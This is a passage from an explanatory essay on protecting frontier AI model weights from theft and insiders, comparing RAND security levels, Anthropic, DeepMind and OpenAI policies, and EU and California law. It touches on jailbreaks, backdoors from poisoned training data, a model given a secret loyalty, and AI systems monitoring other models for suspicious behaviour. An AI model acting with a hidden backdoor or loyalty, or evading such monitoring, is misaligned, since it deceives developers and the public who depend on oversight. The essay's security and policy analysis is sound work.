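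Almost every control in the table slows somebody down. Banerjee and Aarne think this friction keeps companies from adopting many of the measures they recommend, and they want researchers to make the tools easier to use. A researcher who has to wait two days for permission will look for a workaround, which can leave the company less secure than a milder rule would.

### What Anthropic has promised

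The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends controls on malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

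Its reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If the most careful company stopped work to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This is a fair argument about pausing development, but a weaker one about protecting weights. A competitor's poor security does not give a thief Anthropic's model, although he may steal the competitor's model instead.

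There are two exceptions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development or release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such a model have strong protections, it promises at least to match them. Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition is met.

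Anthropic's unconditional promise is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". RAND's SL3 has a similar name but covers different attackers, and it is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It first applied the standard to a model eight days after this change. According to a summary in a public database of AI rules, an earlier version of the policy aimed the standard at weight theft by non-state attackers (Anthropic).

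The engineer in the invented case, whose parents had a visit from an intelligence officer, is a state-compromised insider, so ASL-3 security was not meant to stop her.

Anthropic said the main danger from these models was that many people might use them without safeguards to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, than through theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would make little difference to the risk. This reasoning works if a thief keeps the model private, but one insider who posts the weights online gives them to everyone, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't take back a leaked model.

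The measures themselves are stronger than the exclusion suggests. In October 2024, Anthropic said it was planning, or already had, the following for ASL-3:

- Nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Temporary access would require a reason, a physical security device and a colleague's approval.
- Staff computers would run only approved software.
- Fake model weights would lure intruders into revealing themselves.
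- Specialists would search offices for listening devices.

Several of these match RAND's SL3, and they would make theft harder for any insider. The exclusion means Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop a skilled insider.

### Goals and deadlines

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets out the company's next steps, which it describes as goals rather than firm commitments. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to have made "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas of security. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to this work because it is building more of its own.

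Anthropic's planned security improvements may come too late. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for the industry at that level of capability, but its own broadest security goal is due months after early 2027 and doesn't promise SL4. It also says it cannot assure any specific level of protection against future attackers.

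Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype of how the company's work would run under "extreme security practices", including networks cut off from the internet and matching physical controls. In May 2026, the company moved the first deadline from that month to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

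By October it had built prototype environments and was testing how much they slowed its work. It had not concentrated on the physical controls, but judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It planned to run some models for answering requests in isolated environments soon, which suggests it had become more optimistic about at least part of the idea.

The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now signs all the token traffic inside its systems, and the signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault. Like a checksum, this could show that someone had swapped the model for an altered one, but not that poisoned training data had given the model a backdoor.

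### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale more directly. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommended security roughly at SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's protection would achieve little if others did not match it. SL2 leaves out insiders, so the recommendation for weapons-related models gave weak protection against one of the threats that companies find hardest to stop.

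OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required extra security controls for models with "High" capabilities. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the more dangerous "Critical" category, and said it would halt development of any model in that category until it had one.

### How much outsiders can check

There is little outside evidence about which security level any company has reached. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, gave an informed guess that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3. He was judging from outside the companies, which have since hired many security staff, though attackers have also improved.

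Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its security among other subjects. Its policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The research organisation METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the automation of research, not weight security.

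Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand an outside review. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. This problem is worse for security, because a company has legitimate reasons to hide the details. A reviewer with confidential access could check them without publishing them.

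### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main security duty covers companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

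| Subject | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Signatories protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised access | Developers publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification |
| Insiders | Signatories include insiders among the attackers they defend against, and check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights | The plan has to cover "internal or external parties" |
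| Training data | The suggested measures include checking the data for signs of tampering | No separate requirement |
| Incident reports | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury |

California's definition of an incident leaves out the theft that would be hardest for the public to discover. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly, the theft would probably not cause a traceable injury, so the developer could know about it and have no duty under this part of the law to report it.

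SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own level of protection. Its main effect is to let the state enforce a developer's published security plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could make companies follow their plans, but it could also lead them to commit to less in those plans.

The EU code goes further on insiders and data, though it exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for poisoning, because a weaker model with many users can still do harm if someone has tampered with it.

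New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. None of these rules sets a specific level of protection against foreign states.

### Can a company stop a determined state?

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. RAND gave five years as an example of how long the work might take, which would mean 2029 even if companies had started at once. Companies would have to develop special hardware, rebuild data centres and accept much slower work. A lack of scientific knowledge is not the main obstacle, since RAND left out measures that would require new research or might prove impossible.

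Ladish argued that AI companies would not reach SL5 on their own. He guessed that it would cost about a third of a company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. He thought commercial incentives might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies. His cost estimate is rough, but the argument would still hold if the true share were a tenth.

His own examples also show that government involvement does not guarantee security, even when the government has strong reasons to protect the target. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property of its F-35 fighter jet, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including private details disclosed by applicants for security clearances.

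Governments can still supply help that a company can't easily buy. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences by attacking them. They also want a permanent centre where agencies and developers can exchange warnings. An agency that breaks into other countries' networks knows methods that a commercial tester may never have seen. Governments can give this help without running the companies or controlling their models.

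Those who oppose the strictest security have a good point about research. Suppose that SL5 slowed a developer's progress by 10%, which would cost it 1.2 months a year, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The security would save as much time as it cost only if it reduced the yearly chance of theft by:

1.2 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points

At the theft rates used in the expected-loss example, 0.5% to 2% a year, a developer that cared only about its lead would be better off accepting the risk of weight theft. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the case for SL5 rests mainly on harm to other people, such as the victims of attacks a spy carries out with the stolen model. It would therefore be reasonable for the public to pay for some of the protection.

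There is also some evidence for the objection about power. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams, but acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few researchers who understand the whole system. Anthropic has already limited who sees some of its safety information. Since July 2026, it has promised to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, citing the need for tighter compartments as the company grows. This reduces the number of people who could leak the sensitive parts, but also the number who could notice if something in them is wrong.

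Secrecy would also make it easier for a chief executive to give a model a secret loyalty, because hardly anyone could inspect the training data. Close ties to a government could create the same problem on a larger scale, because officials might gain influence over a powerful model while security rules kept the public from finding out. Outside reviewers with full access would reduce this danger, but each reviewer is another person a spy could recruit.

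Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There is good evidence that companies can't reach SL5 alone, but weaker evidence that they need a government's help to reach SL4, since they could buy or build most of the required measures themselves. The objection that security slows research is strongest against putting all of a company's work behind SL5 barriers. It is much weaker against isolating stored copies of finished models, which few people need to access.

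A company can't wait until its models are dangerous to choose a security level, because some of the hardware and buildings take years to prepare. RAND advises companies to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on any higher-level measures that would otherwise not be ready in time.
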